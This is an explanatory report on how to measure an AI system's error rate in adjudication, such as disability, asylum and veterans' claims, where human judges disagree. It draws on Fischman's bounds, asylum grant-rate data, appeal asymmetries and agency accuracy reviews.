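# Measuring AI error in decisions where human adjudicators disagree

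## What counts as an error when adjudicators disagree

Adjudicators are the judges, caseworkers, claims reviewers and moderators who decide individual cases under general rules. They decide, for example, whether a claimant receives a disability benefit, an asylum seeker may stay, an insurer must pay for a treatment, a defendant is released before trial, or a post stays online. Public agencies and companies now give parts of this work to AI systems. Measuring how often such a system errs requires a ground truth, an answer to treat as correct when scoring it. In much of adjudication nobody has one, because competent adjudicators who read the same file reach different outcomes.

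In a hypothetical case, a 44-year-old warehouse worker with a damaged disc and depression applies for Social Security Disability Insurance, the US federal programme for people whose health prevents them from working. The programme defines disability as an inability to engage in "substantial gainful activity" because of a medically determinable impairment that has lasted or can be expected to last at least twelve months, or that can be expected to result in death. The claimant's psychiatrist writes that she cannot concentrate through a working day, but a doctor who read the file for the agency thinks she could manage simple seated work. Two examiners each take all the evidence into account, but one gives more weight to the psychiatrist and grants the claim, while the other finds the agency's doctor more convincing and denies it.

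Claims like hers are common. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, studied applications from 2005 and 2006, when software in most state offices assigned new claims to examiners more or less in rotation. Using this near-random assignment, they estimated that for 23 per cent of applicants the final outcome, after any appeals, depended on which examiner first received the file. This estimate covers the whole range from strict to lenient examiners, so it is not the chance that two examiners picked at random would disagree. Younger applicants, people with low past earnings and people with mental impairments were overrepresented among the 23 per cent.

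Suppose that an AI system denies the warehouse worker's claim. A critic who calls the denial wrong could mean that it conflicts with the rules, that another adjudicator would have granted the claim, or that a higher body later reversed it. People use "error" for all of these, often in the same argument, but a denial can easily be an error in one sense and not in another.

### Three meanings of error

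In a variation of her case, she fell ill seven months ago, and both the software and everyone in the office deny claimants who have been ill for less than twelve months. The definition also covers impairments that can be *expected* to last twelve months. If hers can, and she meets the rest of the test, the denial conflicts with the rules. Yet no colleague would have decided otherwise, and nobody will reverse the denial if she gives up.

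In the original version, where the two doctors disagree, the rules may well permit either outcome. If they do, the denial breaks no rule, even though another examiner would have granted the claim, and a reviewer who defers to reasonable decisions will uphold the denial.

Or suppose that the file held no psychiatric evidence when the system denied the claim. Every examiner would rightly have denied it on that file. Two months later the claimant sends in the psychiatrist's report, and a reviewer grants the benefit. The denial has been reversed, though neither decision broke the rules and no two people disagreed about the same evidence.

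The legal scholar Joshua Fischman formally defined three measures in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (2014). *Inconsistency* is the probability that two judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. *Indeterminacy* is the share of cases in which the law does not require a unique result. *Error*, the only one of the three that is properly called an error rate, is the share of decisions that conflict with the result the law does require.

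Fischman illustrates the difference between agreement and correctness with a hypothetical court of two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way. They are perfectly consistent. If a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, inconsistency rises and the error rate falls. An evaluator who scored an AI system in the third judge's position by its agreement with the other two would conclude that the AI was the one making errors. Matching grant rates are even weaker evidence of correctness, because two judges who each find for the plaintiff in half of their cases may agree on every case or on none.

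When two officials decide the same claim in opposite ways, one of them has erred if the rules require a single outcome, but neither has if the rules are indeterminate and leave the matter open. Unequal grant rates between judges therefore imply a minimum error rate only under an assumption about how many cases are open. Legal philosophers have never agreed on that number. Ronald Dworkin held that the law always supplies an answer, H. L. A. Hart thought it clear in most cases and open in some, and many of the American legal realists thought it open very often. The law review article *Empirical Doctrine* argues that no imaginable empirical method could measure how determinate legal doctrine is. Fischman's position is closer to this than it sounds, since he accepts that the data alone cannot reveal indeterminacy and claims only to show which combinations of indeterminacy and error are possible.

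For the warehouse worker, an evaluator may be entitled to call the AI's denial *defensible* at most, because the written rules permit both denial and approval. The disagreement still does harm, because two people with the same impairments can leave the same office with different incomes, and neither could have predicted their own result.

### Why adjudicators disagree

Most writers now describe this kind of variation with vocabulary from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021). The book defines noise as unwanted variability in judgement and divides it into level, pattern and occasion noise.

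Level noise is a difference in average severity between adjudicators, as when one examiner grants more claims than another. Maestas told a congressional subcommittee that disability examiners' allowance rates had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, even after adjustment for age, type of health problem and other case characteristics, according to ThinkAdvisor's *RAND analyst some SSDI examiners are easy graders* (2012).

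Pattern noise is a difference in how adjudicators respond to particular kinds of case. Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, gives the example of one judge who is reluctant to award benefits for depression or anxiety but quite willing to award them for chronic pain, and another with the opposite tendency. The two might grant the same share of claims overall. Disagreements about how to read a vague rule or whose testimony to believe are often pattern noise.

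Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgments from day to day. The evidence for it is well known but contested. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, by Danziger and colleagues, linked parole rulings to the timing of the judges' meal breaks. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that much of the pattern arose because the cases were not heard in random order. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which reviews this exchange, also cites a finding that judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team lost a game it was expected to win.

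*Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and the average gap between two randomly chosen judges was three and a half years. According to the book, pattern noise is the largest of the three components of noise in many settings. If so, comparing grant rates, which picks up level noise, can miss most of the disagreement.

In a threshold model, a claim has true strength *q* and each adjudicator has a personal threshold *t*. In the usual account, the adjudicator sees *q* perfectly and grants the claim when *q* > *t*, so all disagreement comes from different thresholds. The economist Norris adds a reading error *e*, so the adjudicator grants the claim when *q* + *e* > *t*. Two examiners with identical thresholds can then disagree about the warehouse worker because they misjudged her file in different directions. A clearer rule about how disabled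 a claimant must be to qualify would make thresholds more alike, while better medical evidence would reduce reading errors.

For numerical judgements there is an exact relation, which National Academies slides on the subject give as:

Global error = Bias² + Noise²

Bias is how far the average judgement is from the true value, and noise is how much the judgements vary. An evaluator can measure noise without knowing the true value by giving the same file to several adjudicators, but measuring bias requires the true value. Without it, evaluators can measure only the disagreement between adjudicators, and they may mistake that for the total human error.

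Sunstein also says that algorithms "give the same answer every time, so they cannot be noisy", which is true of a fixed scoring formula but not of language models as people commonly run them. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI judges that borrows its methods from military wargaming, had one model rule repeatedly on the same submissions. The model's repeat rulings differed in about 3 per cent of pairs when it used a structured method and in 14 to 17 per cent when it judged freely.

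Models also disagree with one another, most of all where the text is hardest. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested four models on separating what an automated verifier can check from what it cannot. Their agreement (measured by kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 where the answer was clear, and from 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text. The models' boundaries crossed, so no model was consistently the most cautious, which is another instance of pattern noise. An evaluation of an AI adjudicator has to run each case more than once, because a single run may not give the system's usual answer.

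### The review ladder

The warehouse worker can challenge her denial through four levels of review, described in the Social Security Administration's *Disagree with Your Disability Decision?* (2021). Other fields have different review bodies and deadlines, but the US disability system is a useful model because its rules specify what each reviewer may look at.

| Step | Who can start it | New evidence | What the reviewer asks |
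|---|---|---|---|
| First decision, by a state examiner | The claimant, by applying | Yes | Does the claimant meet the definition of disability? |
| Reconsideration, by someone new | The claimant | Yes | The same question, on a complete review |
| Hearing, before an administrative law judge | The claimant | Yes, including witnesses | The same question, decided afresh |
| Appeals Council | The claimant, or the Council itself | Only under strict conditions | Was there a legal error, an abuse of discretion, a finding without substantial evidence, or a broad policy issue? |
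| Federal district court | The claimant | No; the court works from the existing record | Did substantial evidence support the findings of fact, and was the law applied correctly? |

Under the Social Security Administration's *§ 404.970. Cases the Appeals Council will review*, the Council considers late evidence only if it is new and material, relates to the period up to the hearing decision, and has a reasonable probability of changing the outcome. The claimant also needs a good reason for not sending it earlier, such as serious illness or a fire that destroyed the records.

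A reversal therefore means something different at each step. At reconsideration or at a hearing, it may reflect a correction, a second opinion or a new medical report, and the statistic alone does not distinguish between them. A reversal by the Council or a court is stronger evidence of a defect in the decision or its reasoning. But the Council or a court may also remand the case, which sends it back to be decided again without settling who should win.

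People read too much into affirmances. The Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) concerned a former construction worker with degenerative disc disease, hepatitis C and depression. A vocational expert testified that the economy had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs of a kind he could do, but she declined to hand over the private surveys behind her numbers. The administrative law judge relied on her testimony and denied benefits for the period before May 2013. The Court upheld the denial by six votes to three, holding that such a refusal does not automatically disqualify the testimony. The majority wrote that substantial evidence is "more than a mere scintilla" and that the threshold "is not high". The Court was not asked to decide whether Biestek could in fact have worked.

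Asylum claimants face a similar barrier. In March 2026, in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, the Court unanimously applied the substantial-evidence standard to findings about persecution. The applicant must show evidence so compelling that no reasonable factfinder could have decided against them, as Dallas reports in *Court unanimously sides with government in immigration dispute*. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) treats the ruling as narrowing judicial oversight. For an evaluator, this means that a court upholding a denial under this standard has found the denial defensible, and that the opposite decision on the same record might also have survived.

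### Why appeals are one-sided

With one exception, only the claimant can start each review on the ladder. A claimant who wins has no reason to appeal, and a disability hearing has no opposing party to appeal instead, since the judge conducts it in what the regulations call a "non-adversarial manner". A wrongful grant therefore usually goes unreviewed, and the claimant receives monthly payments.

Two AI systems can have the same number of decisions reversed on appeal but very different error rates. Suppose each decides 1,000 claims and wrongly denies 50. The first also wrongly grants 10 claims and the second wrongly grants 200, so their error rates are 6 per cent and 25 per cent of all decisions. If every wrongly denied claimant appeals and wins, and nobody else does, each system has 50 reversals. A system that granted every claim would have none, however many of those grants were wrong.

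Some people who are wrongly denied don't appeal because they lack a lawyer, are too ill, or believe the denial letter is correct. Reversal figures, including the often-quoted ones for Medicare Advantage insurers, therefore cover only the denials that someone contested.

US law partly corrects for the missing grants in the disability system by requiring the Social Security Administration to check at least half of the grants made by state offices before payment begins. In fiscal year 2024, according to the agency's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, its staff reviewed 354,496 grants, returned 14,616 (4.1 per cent) as deficient, and expected 5,707 (1.6 per cent) to become denials. The error rate therefore depends on whether any deficiency counts as an error or only one that would reverse the decision, since most of the deficient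 files were expected to remain grants.

The agency expected only about 3,100 of the 5,707 new denials to stand after the claimants' appeals. It therefore expected later adjudicators to restore benefits in more than four in ten of the grants that its own checks would undo. Some of those claimants will have brought new evidence, and the checkers may have been right on the file they had. Still, anyone using the checkers' verdicts as ground truth would first have to decide how to treat the appeals.

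Unlike the other levels of appeal, the Appeals Council can take up cases on its own motion. Guidance from the Social Security Administration (2016) provides for a random sample of favourable and unfavourable hearing decisions that nobody appealed, large enough to give statistically valid results for each region. Such a sample is much closer to what an evaluator needs than any count of appeals. However, the Social Security Administration's *§ 404.969. Appeals Council initiates review* forbids sampling by the identity of the decision-maker. If an AI system counted as a decision-maker, the Council could not single out that system's decisions for sampling.

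### Systems that decide, recommend or summarise

In the cases discussed so far, the AI system issued the denial itself. Sunstein distinguishes algorithms that decide from algorithms that advise, and calls the ones that decide more controversial. An advisory system can do at least two quite different jobs. It may recommend an outcome, or it may only summarize the file for the official who chooses one.

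When an AI system makes the decision, an evaluator can compare its output directly with what the rules require. Any error is the fault of both the system and the office that chose to rely on it.

When a system recommends and an official decides, the appeal body sees only the official's decision. The official may adopt a bad recommendation, correct it, or override a good one. A reversed denial might therefore be the official's error in overriding a sound recommendation, while a bad recommendation that the official corrected does not appear in the appeal figures. The evaluator has to keep a record of what the system recommended before the official acted.

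Human overrides are not a neutral safety check either. In the Dutch disability insurance system, an algorithm proposes jobs that an applicant could still do, and human assessors can remove those they consider infeasible, which can raise the applicant's assessed degree of disability. Garcia-Gomez (2023), in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, found that assessors were more likely to intervene in this way for lower-wage applicants than for higher-wage ones. Assessors also differed more from one another on lower-wage claims. Some of the interventions may have been good corrections, since assessors had information that the algorithm lacked. But an evaluator who scored the algorithm by how often assessors overrode it would partly be measuring how assessors respond to an applicant's wages.

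A summarising system makes no proposal, but what it leaves out can affect the decision. Suppose it condenses the warehouse worker's 600-page file to two pages and omits the psychiatrist's remark about concentration. The examiner then applies the rules correctly to an incomplete account and denies the claim. This error is easier to establish than the other two, because the evaluator can check whether the remark is in the file without taking a view on whether the worker is disabled. The evaluator needs judgement only to decide which omissions matter. An appeal would expose the omission only if the reviewer went back to the full file, and a reviewer who worked from the same two pages would probably uphold the denial.

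## Unequal grant rates among New York asylum judges

When nobody can establish the right outcome of a case, researchers usually compare adjudicators with each other. Much of the best evidence comes from asylum claims in the United States. Several hundred Department of Justice immigration judges decide tens of thousands of these claims a year under a single legal test. The applicant must have a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. Researchers have obtained the outcomes of each judge's cases through freedom of information requests.

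*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed immigration court decisions from January 2000 to August 2004. In New York, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Albanian applicants, while another granted it to 96 per cent. For applicants from fifteen countries that produce many successful claims, New York's 31 judges granted 52 per cent of claims on average, but nine of them had rates below 26 per cent or above 78 per cent.

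Grant rates also varied by city, with Chinese applicants winning 7 per cent of their cases in Atlanta and 76 per cent in Orlando. This comparison is weaker evidence about judges, because applicants in the two cities may have different claims. Such differences mostly don't explain gaps between judges in the same courthouse, because of how the courts assign cases.

### Why random assignment matters

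Court administrators distribute asylum cases to even out the judges' workloads, without regard to the merits. If they sent the weak claims to one judge, her low grant rate would not show that she was severe. When assignment is random, each judge's docket is a sample from the same pool of claims, so her grant rate estimates the share of the pool she would have granted if she had decided every case. A gap between two judges that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the judges.

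Grant rates also varied with legal representation. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that applicants with legal representation won 45.6 per cent of their cases, while those without it won 16.3 per cent. However, lawyers are not assigned at random and may prefer clients with strong claims, so part of the gap could have existed without them.

Immigration courts do not assign cases perfectly at random. One judge in a court may take the cases of unaccompanied children, returning cases usually go back to their first judge, and administrators sometimes intervene to correct an imbalance. Fischman, whose definitions of inconsistency, indeterminacy and error appear above, dealt with this by studying a much narrower set of claims. He used only "affirmative" claims by Chinese nationals in the New York court in 2003. Affirmative claims begin with a voluntary application rather than as a defence against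 deportation. He excluded defensive claims because many involved people in detention, whose cases may not go to judges at random. This left 2,593 cases.

He also counted withdrawn and abandoned claims as denials, although many researchers exclude them because no judge ruled on the merits. Applicants were more likely to give up when they drew a judge who seldom granted asylum, so excluding those claims would have made the strict judges look more lenient than they were. Scoring an AI system only on claims that reached a ruling carries the same risk if people abandon their claims more often when they expect to lose.

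Among the 27 judges who had decided at least fifty of these claims, grant rates ranged from 2 per cent to 89 per cent. The rates were spread fairly evenly across that range, so a few outliers at either end do not explain the disparity.

### From grant rates to disagreement

An evaluator would like to know how often two judges would decide the same claim differently. Only one judge decides each claim, so the records cannot show this rate directly, but they do limit what it could be.

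Let one judge grant a share *p* of all claims and another a share *q*, and let *x* be the share that both would grant. Then the first judge alone grants *p* − *x*, and the second alone grants *q* − *x*. Adding the two gives the share on which they disagree:

Disagreement = *p* + *q* − 2*x*

The overlap *x* is at most the smaller of *p* and *q*, and at that value the disagreement is as small as possible, |*p* − *q*|. The overlap is at least 0, or at least *p* + *q* − 1 if *p* and *q* add up to more than 1. At that minimum, the disagreement is as large as possible, which is the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*.

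Fischman tests the formula on two Supreme Court justices, whose votes in the same cases are public. From 2000 to 2009, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 per cent of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62 per cent. Those rates alone show only that the two disagreed in between 33 and 91 per cent of cases. Comparing their votes case by case shows that they disagreed in 41 per cent, near the bottom of that range.

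The range of possible disagreement is much narrower for judges at opposite extremes. If their observed grant rates are taken as exact, the New York judges who granted 2 per cent and 89 per cent of claims would have disagreed about between 87 and 91 per cent of claims. The range is widest, from zero to 100 per cent, for two judges who each grant half of their claims.

Equal grant rates are poor evidence of agreement. An asylum officer at a regional office has usually considered a claim before it reaches an immigration judge, and Ramji-Nogales and colleagues praised one regional office for its consistency in Ethiopian cases. Its officers granted 72 per cent on average, and none was far from that figure. Yet two officers who each grant 72 per cent of claims could disagree about as many as 56 per cent of them, if each would grant every claim the other denies. The officers may well have agreed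 about nearly all the Ethiopian cases, but their grant rates do not establish that they did.

Fischman measures a whole court's inconsistency by averaging over every pair of judges. The lower limit is the average gap between their grant rates. A court reaches it only if its judges rank the cases alike and disagree only about where to draw the line, so that a lenient judge grants every claim that a stricter one does. The upper limit applies when grants are spread as evenly as possible, so that about the same number of judges would grant each claim. For the New York claims, average inconsistency was between 28.8 and 51.7 per cent, which means that a second judge picked at random would have reversed the outcome in more than a quarter of the cases and perhaps in half of them.

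The upper figure could be right even though judges surely share some idea of what a strong claim looks like, because the obvious cases tend to leave the system early. If the strongest and weakest disputes settle before trial, the rest may look equally strong to everybody, and judges who would agree about disputes in general might not agree at all about these. New York's judges saw these Chinese applicants only after an asylum officer had declined to grant their claims, so officers had probably already granted the clearest claims.

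### From disagreement to error

Suppose the law requires a grant in a share *a* of claims, permits either outcome in a share *u*, and requires denial in the rest. A judge who makes no mistakes will grant between *a* and *a* + *u* of all claims. If a judge's grant rate *p* is below *a*, she has wrongly denied at least *a* − *p* of all claims. If it is above *a* + *u*, she has wrongly granted at least *p* − *a* − *u*. If it is within the range, her rate doesn't prove any error, though she may still have granted the wrong claims.

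Nobody knows *a* or *u*. For each value of *u*, Fischman tries every possible value of *a* and keeps the one that gives the judges the lowest average error. Plotting these lowest errors against *u* gives a curve. Given the judges' grant rates, combinations of indeterminacy and error below the curve are impossible, and all those above it remain possible.

Fischman illustrates this with an invented court of seven judges who grant 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 per cent of claims. If every claim has one right answer, *u* is zero, and the judges make the fewest errors if the law requires grants in 30 per cent of cases, the rate of the middle judge. The seven judges differ from that rate by 20, 10, 5, 0, 5, 20 and 30 points, an average of 12.9, so at least 12.9 per cent of all decisions must be wrong. At the other extreme, if no judge errs, the law must leave at least half of the claims open, because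 the strictest and the most lenient judge are 50 points apart. Fischman gives these two ends of the curve, and the points between them can be calculated in the same way.

| Share of claims the law leaves open | Lowest possible error rate, as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 0% |

New York's actual judges do worse. If each of the 2,593 claims had one right answer, at least 20 per cent of the decisions were wrong. If a fifth of the claims were open, at least 10 per cent were wrong. The judges could all have been free of error only if the law left at least 84 per cent of the claims open, which is a lot to concede about a statute that is supposed to decide who may stay. (The gap between the highest and lowest observed rates is 87 points; the estimate is probably a little lower because Fischman corrects for the way small samples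 exaggerate differences.)

These figures come from Fischman's conference draft. In a note, he warned of problems with the simulations behind his confidence intervals, but he expected little to change because the sampling uncertainty was small compared with the width of the bounds. The abstract of the 2014 journal article describes his three measures and the immigration court example in nearly the same terms, without numbers.

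The New York error rates are all minimums, because the method compares judges' grant rates and cannot detect mistakes that the judges share. "Error" here also includes wrong findings of fact, such as disbelieving a truthful applicant, even if the judge states the law correctly. Fischman suggests that some of the New York judges may simply have been more sceptical of applicants than others.

The curve also doesn't identify which judges were wrong. The middle judge comes out best only because the calculation minimises the total. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues similarly say in a footnote that a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be deciding fairly while colleagues are not. They found that female judges granted 53.8 per cent of claims and male judges 37.3 per cent. Few people would think the law explains that difference, but the figures don't show whether the women granted too often, the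 men too rarely, or both.

An evaluator can draw stronger conclusions by adding an assumption. For example, Fischman discusses the assumption that judges are right when nearly all of them would decide a case the same way. Some legal philosophers would consider this nearly true by definition, because they think law consists of what officials accept as law. An applicant who believes that the whole court misunderstands conditions in her country would not accept it.

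### The agreement ceiling

Developers often test a legal AI system by comparing its outputs with past decisions, each made by whichever judge happened to get the case. Suppose a developer tests a system this way on the seven-judge court, and the system always predicts what the majority of the seven would do. No system that lacks the assigned judge's name can score higher. The score depends on how the judges' grants overlap.

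If the judges rank the claims in the same order, the majority grants the strongest 30 per cent. The system always agrees with the middle judge. It agrees with the judge who grants 10 per cent of claims in 80 per cent of cases, and with the judge who grants 60 per cent in 70 per cent of cases. Across all the judges, it agrees on average with the assigned judge in 87 per cent of cases.

If the grants are instead spread as evenly as possible, two or three judges would grant each claim, so the majority always favours denial. A system that predicts the majority therefore denies every claim, and agrees with the assigned judge in only 67 per cent of cases.

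| Average agreement in the seven-judge court | Judges rank claims alike | Grants spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Between two different judges | 79% | 50% |
| Between the assigned judge and a system that predicts the majority | 87% | 67% |
| Between the assigned judge and a system that denies every claim | 67% | 67% |

A score of 67 per cent could thus be the best possible result, or the one a system would get without reading anything. The developer cannot tell which from the judges' grant rates, because they are the same in both columns.

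In both columns, the system that predicts the majority also agrees with judges more often than they agree with each other, because it always takes the more popular side. A vendor could report this truthfully, and it would sound like a claim of superior accuracy.

When judges rank claims alike, the 13-point shortfall from a perfect score equals Fischman's minimum error for this court because both come from the same calculation. A system that does not know which of the seven judges will hear a case has a single grant rate, *g*, so it must disagree with a judge whose grant rate is *p* in at least |*g* − *p*| of cases. The average of these gaps is smallest, at 12.9 per cent, when *g* is the middle rate, 30 per cent. Fischman's calculation uses the correct answers in place of the system's.

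If every claim has one right answer, the New York judges' grant rates imply that at least 20 per cent of their decisions were wrong. A system that doesn't know which judge decided a claim therefore couldn't be expected to agree with more than about 80 per cent of the decisions. The judges would have agreed with each other in between 48 and 71 per cent of cases. If a system agreed with 75 per cent of the decisions and an evaluator reported a 25 per cent error rate, the evaluator would be counting much of the judges' disagreement as the system's error.

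A system with a higher agreement score can also make more errors. Suppose the law requires the seven judges who rank claims alike to grant the strongest 50 per cent. A system that decided every case correctly would agree with the assigned judge 80 per cent of the time. The system that copies the majority would agree 87 per cent of the time but wrongly deny a fifth of all applicants, so a developer who chose between them by agreement with past decisions would choose the less accurate one.

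A system can exceed the ceiling if it knows which judge has the case, because it can then predict that judge's habits. *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, by Sagun, Şirin, Chen and colleagues, used machine learning to predict the outcomes of American asylum cases and treats its success as a concern about justice. That is a sensible use of such a model, but accuracy gained from the judge's name does not measure how well a system applies asylum law. A developer who wants to measure that should remove from the inputs the judge's name and anything that reveals it, such as the courtroom number.

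### Narrowing the range

Bounds as wide as 28.8 to 51.7 per cent are of limited use for assessing whether a reform worked, because the ranges before and after it will usually overlap. The two main ways Fischman describes to narrow the bounds are using information about the cases and finding cases that more than one judge has decided.

Case information helps narrow the bounds on how often judges disagree when they are lenient about different kinds of claim. Suppose two judges each grant half of all claims. From those overall rates alone, they could disagree about anything from zero to 100 per cent of cases. Now suppose that one grants 80 per cent of claims based on religion and 20 per cent of those based on politics, the other does the reverse, and the two kinds of claim are equally common. Within each kind, their rates differ by 60 points, so they must disagree about at least 60 per cent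 of cases. Splitting cases in this way never makes the bounds worse, but it leaves the lower limit unchanged if the same judge is more lenient in every group.

Ryan Copus and Ryan Hübert have applied this approach to appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, using case details to look for inconsistency that overall rates do not show. Copus's *Statistical Precedent Allocating Judicial Attention* (2020) addresses the related problem of how an overloaded appeals court should divide its judges' time.

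*How Many Cases Are Easy?* (Fischman, 2020) also examines asylum appeals in the Ninth Circuit. It assumes only that reasonable judges should not disagree in easy cases, and estimates which combinations of hard cases and clear errors fit the votes. The Ninth Circuit's judges disagreed so widely in asylum cases that many cases must have been hard, many decisions clearly wrong, or both. Votes in labour and environmental cases in the District of Columbia Circuit, by contrast, were compatible with 90 per cent of cases being easy and only 1 per cent of decisions being clear errors. A benchmark's scoring method may therefore work tolerably in one area of law but be useless in another.

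The most direct way to get repeat decisions is to give several judges the same file. In 1974 Partridge and Eldridge asked fifty federal district judges to propose sentences in identical cases. Their sentences differed greatly, and most of the disparity did not come from a few judges who were always harsh or always lenient. Sceptics object that a judge answering a questionnaire hears no advocates, writes no opinion and does not actually sentence anyone. Appeal panels avoid that problem because several judges vote on a real case. But the judges discuss the case first and often prefer to be unanimous, and the cases that reach them are not a random sample.

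*Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) studies a setting that avoids some of these difficulties. When Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board rejects a refugee claim, the applicant can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. One judge decides whether the applicant has an arguable case. If so, the case goes to a full hearing, usually before another judge, and the applicant wins only if that judge agrees. The court assigns judges at both stages more or less at random.

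Two judges might each let through ten of every hundred applicants at the first stage, with six of the first judge's ten going on to win but only three of the second's. The judges began with comparable groups, and the same pool of judges heard the cases afterwards, so the difference must come from which applicants each judge chose. The first judge is better at picking out cases that her colleagues also find strong. With many judges and many cases, Norris could estimate each judge's leniency separately from her consistency, which is impossible from grant rates alone.

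Two judges who approve the same share of applicants would show no disparity in a comparison of grant rates, but Norris estimated that they would still disagree on 13.2 per cent of applicants. Because their approval rates are equal, each would approve half of these applicants, or 6.6 per cent of the total, whom the other would reject. According to Norris, this is 57.6 per cent of the average judge's approvals, which implies an approval rate of about 11.5 per cent. Two judges who each approved that share independently at random would disagree on about 20 per cent of applicants, so the actual judges were closer to random decisions than to perfect agreement.

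Norris also estimated that if every applicant got a full hearing, the court would overturn 19.4 per cent of the Board's refusals, compared with about 6 per cent under the existing system. Most of the refusals that a judge would have overturned after a hearing never reached one. The number of reversals therefore greatly understated how many of the Board's refusals would fail a full review, and it would have done the same for an AI system in the Board's place.

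Some of his other results suggest that the inconsistency depends partly on skill. Judges became much more consistent in their first year and continued to improve for at least a decade. A heavy workload made newer judges less consistent, but not experienced ones. Refugee lawyers' opinions of individual judges also matched his estimates fairly well.

The model depends on assumptions that an evaluator might not want to make about an AI system. It treats the strength of a case as a single quantity that all judges are trying to perceive, and it checks each judge against other judges. A prejudice shared by the whole court would therefore count as a correct perception of strength. A judge who alone understood some point of law would appear to misread cases, like the one correct judge in Fischman's hypothetical court. Norris has some evidence that judges disagreed because they misread cases, not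 because they held different views of the law, but he calls it only suggestive.

### Labels that age

All of these methods assume that a judge would decide the same claim the same way whenever it was heard. That may be close enough to true for a single year in one court, but it fails badly over longer periods, and most collections of past decisions that a developer might use as labels cover several years.

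The disparities in New York have persisted. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a research project that collects government records, lists grant rates for individual New York City judges ranging from 2.6 to 92.4 per cent. Those rates pool six years of decisions and all nationalities, so differences between dockets explain some of the range. Immigration judges nationwide granted asylum in 38.2 per cent of cases in August 2024 and 19.2 per cent in August 2025. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 5.5 per cent, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026).

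A system that denied every claim would have agreed with the judges in about 62 per cent of cases in August 2024, 81 per cent a year later, and more than 94 per cent in June 2026, a rise of over thirty points with no change in the system. Agreement would have fallen for a system that had learned to grant at the 2024 rate. By the two-judge formula, that system would have disagreed with at least 32 per cent of the June 2026 decisions, if the claims in the two periods were comparable.

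Part of the fall came from turnover among the judges. TRAC counts 279 immigration judges who left or lost their jobs during fiscal 2025 and 2026, out of 735 employed at the end of fiscal 2024. Of the 743 who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, 43 per cent had been serving before President Trump took office. Many of the judges who stayed also denied asylum more often. TRAC followed 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026, and three-quarters of them denied a larger share at the end than at the beginning. Among those whose denial rate rose, the median increase was 28 percentage points.

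TRAC notes that a judge's denial rate also reflects current policy, the types of case on the docket and whether the applicants are in detention. The figures do not separate these influences from a change in the judges' own standards. If the applicants' claims had become much weaker, or the law much stricter, the old and new decisions could both be right. Otherwise, many decisions in at least one of the periods were wrong, and a developer who retrained a system on the latest decisions could not be sure of making it more accurate.

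The grant rate also depends on which cases are counted. According to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Asylum Decisions*, judges granted 26,545 claims and denied 82,263 in fiscal 2025, a grant rate of 24 per cent. The rate falls to 15 per cent if abandoned and withdrawn claims are counted as losses, as Fischman did. Abandoned claims nearly tripled in a year, from 18,436 to 51,446. If applicants still give up more often when they are assigned a strict judge, a test set made only of grants and denials now omits many more of the cases in which the choice of judge affected the outcome.

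## Internal accuracy scores and court rulings at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals

Grant rates cannot show which individual decisions were wrong, so some agencies have lawyers read a random sample of decisions and count the mistakes. The Board of Veterans' Appeals has done this since 1998. Its judges hear veterans' appeals of claims decisions by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), mostly about disability compensation. The Board has usually reported that more than nine in ten of its decisions are free of error. Yet the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which reviews the Board's decisions, sends back about four in five of those that veterans appeal. An AI system that decided cases exactly as the Board does could therefore score above 90 percent in the Board's own review and still have most of its appealed decisions sent back by the court.

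### How the Board scores itself

Elizabeth Curda of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the review in her testimony to a House subcommittee, *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). She said that staff attorneys check about 300 randomly chosen draft decisions a month against checklists. They must respect the judges' discretion, so they look only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable". An attorney who suspects an error raises it at a meeting, and it counts only if most of the attorneys and the head of the office agree. The office then sends a memo to the judge, who decides whether to change the draft.

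An error can be a mistake of fact or law without which the outcome would have been manifestly different. It can also be a failure to follow the proper procedure, or a mistake that could significantly affect the veteran's dealings with the Board, whether or not the outcome would change. The accuracy rate is the share of sampled drafts with no such error. In fiscal year 2022 the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the appeals system that VA introduced in 2019, for an accuracy rate of 91.9 per cent. In *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (2026), Bradley Hennings, a former Board judge whose law firm now represents veterans, reports 159 errors in 3,598 decisions in fiscal year 2024. At least 95.6 per cent of those decisions therefore had no error.

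The yearly margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points, according to the Board's documents. That margin accounts for chance in which cases were sampled, but not for errors that the attorneys missed or agreed not to count.

The "undebatable" standard also misses a difference that matters a great deal to veterans. An AI system that denied every claim on which judges could reasonably differ would receive the same accuracy score as an otherwise identical system that granted them all.

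The score also depends on which errors the Board counts. GAO (2002) thought the published rate was too low because it included format errors that would never lead a court to reverse or remand a decision. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) reports that the Board had since stopped counting these errors. An evaluator comparing scores from before and after could have mistaken the effect of this change for an improvement in the judges' work.

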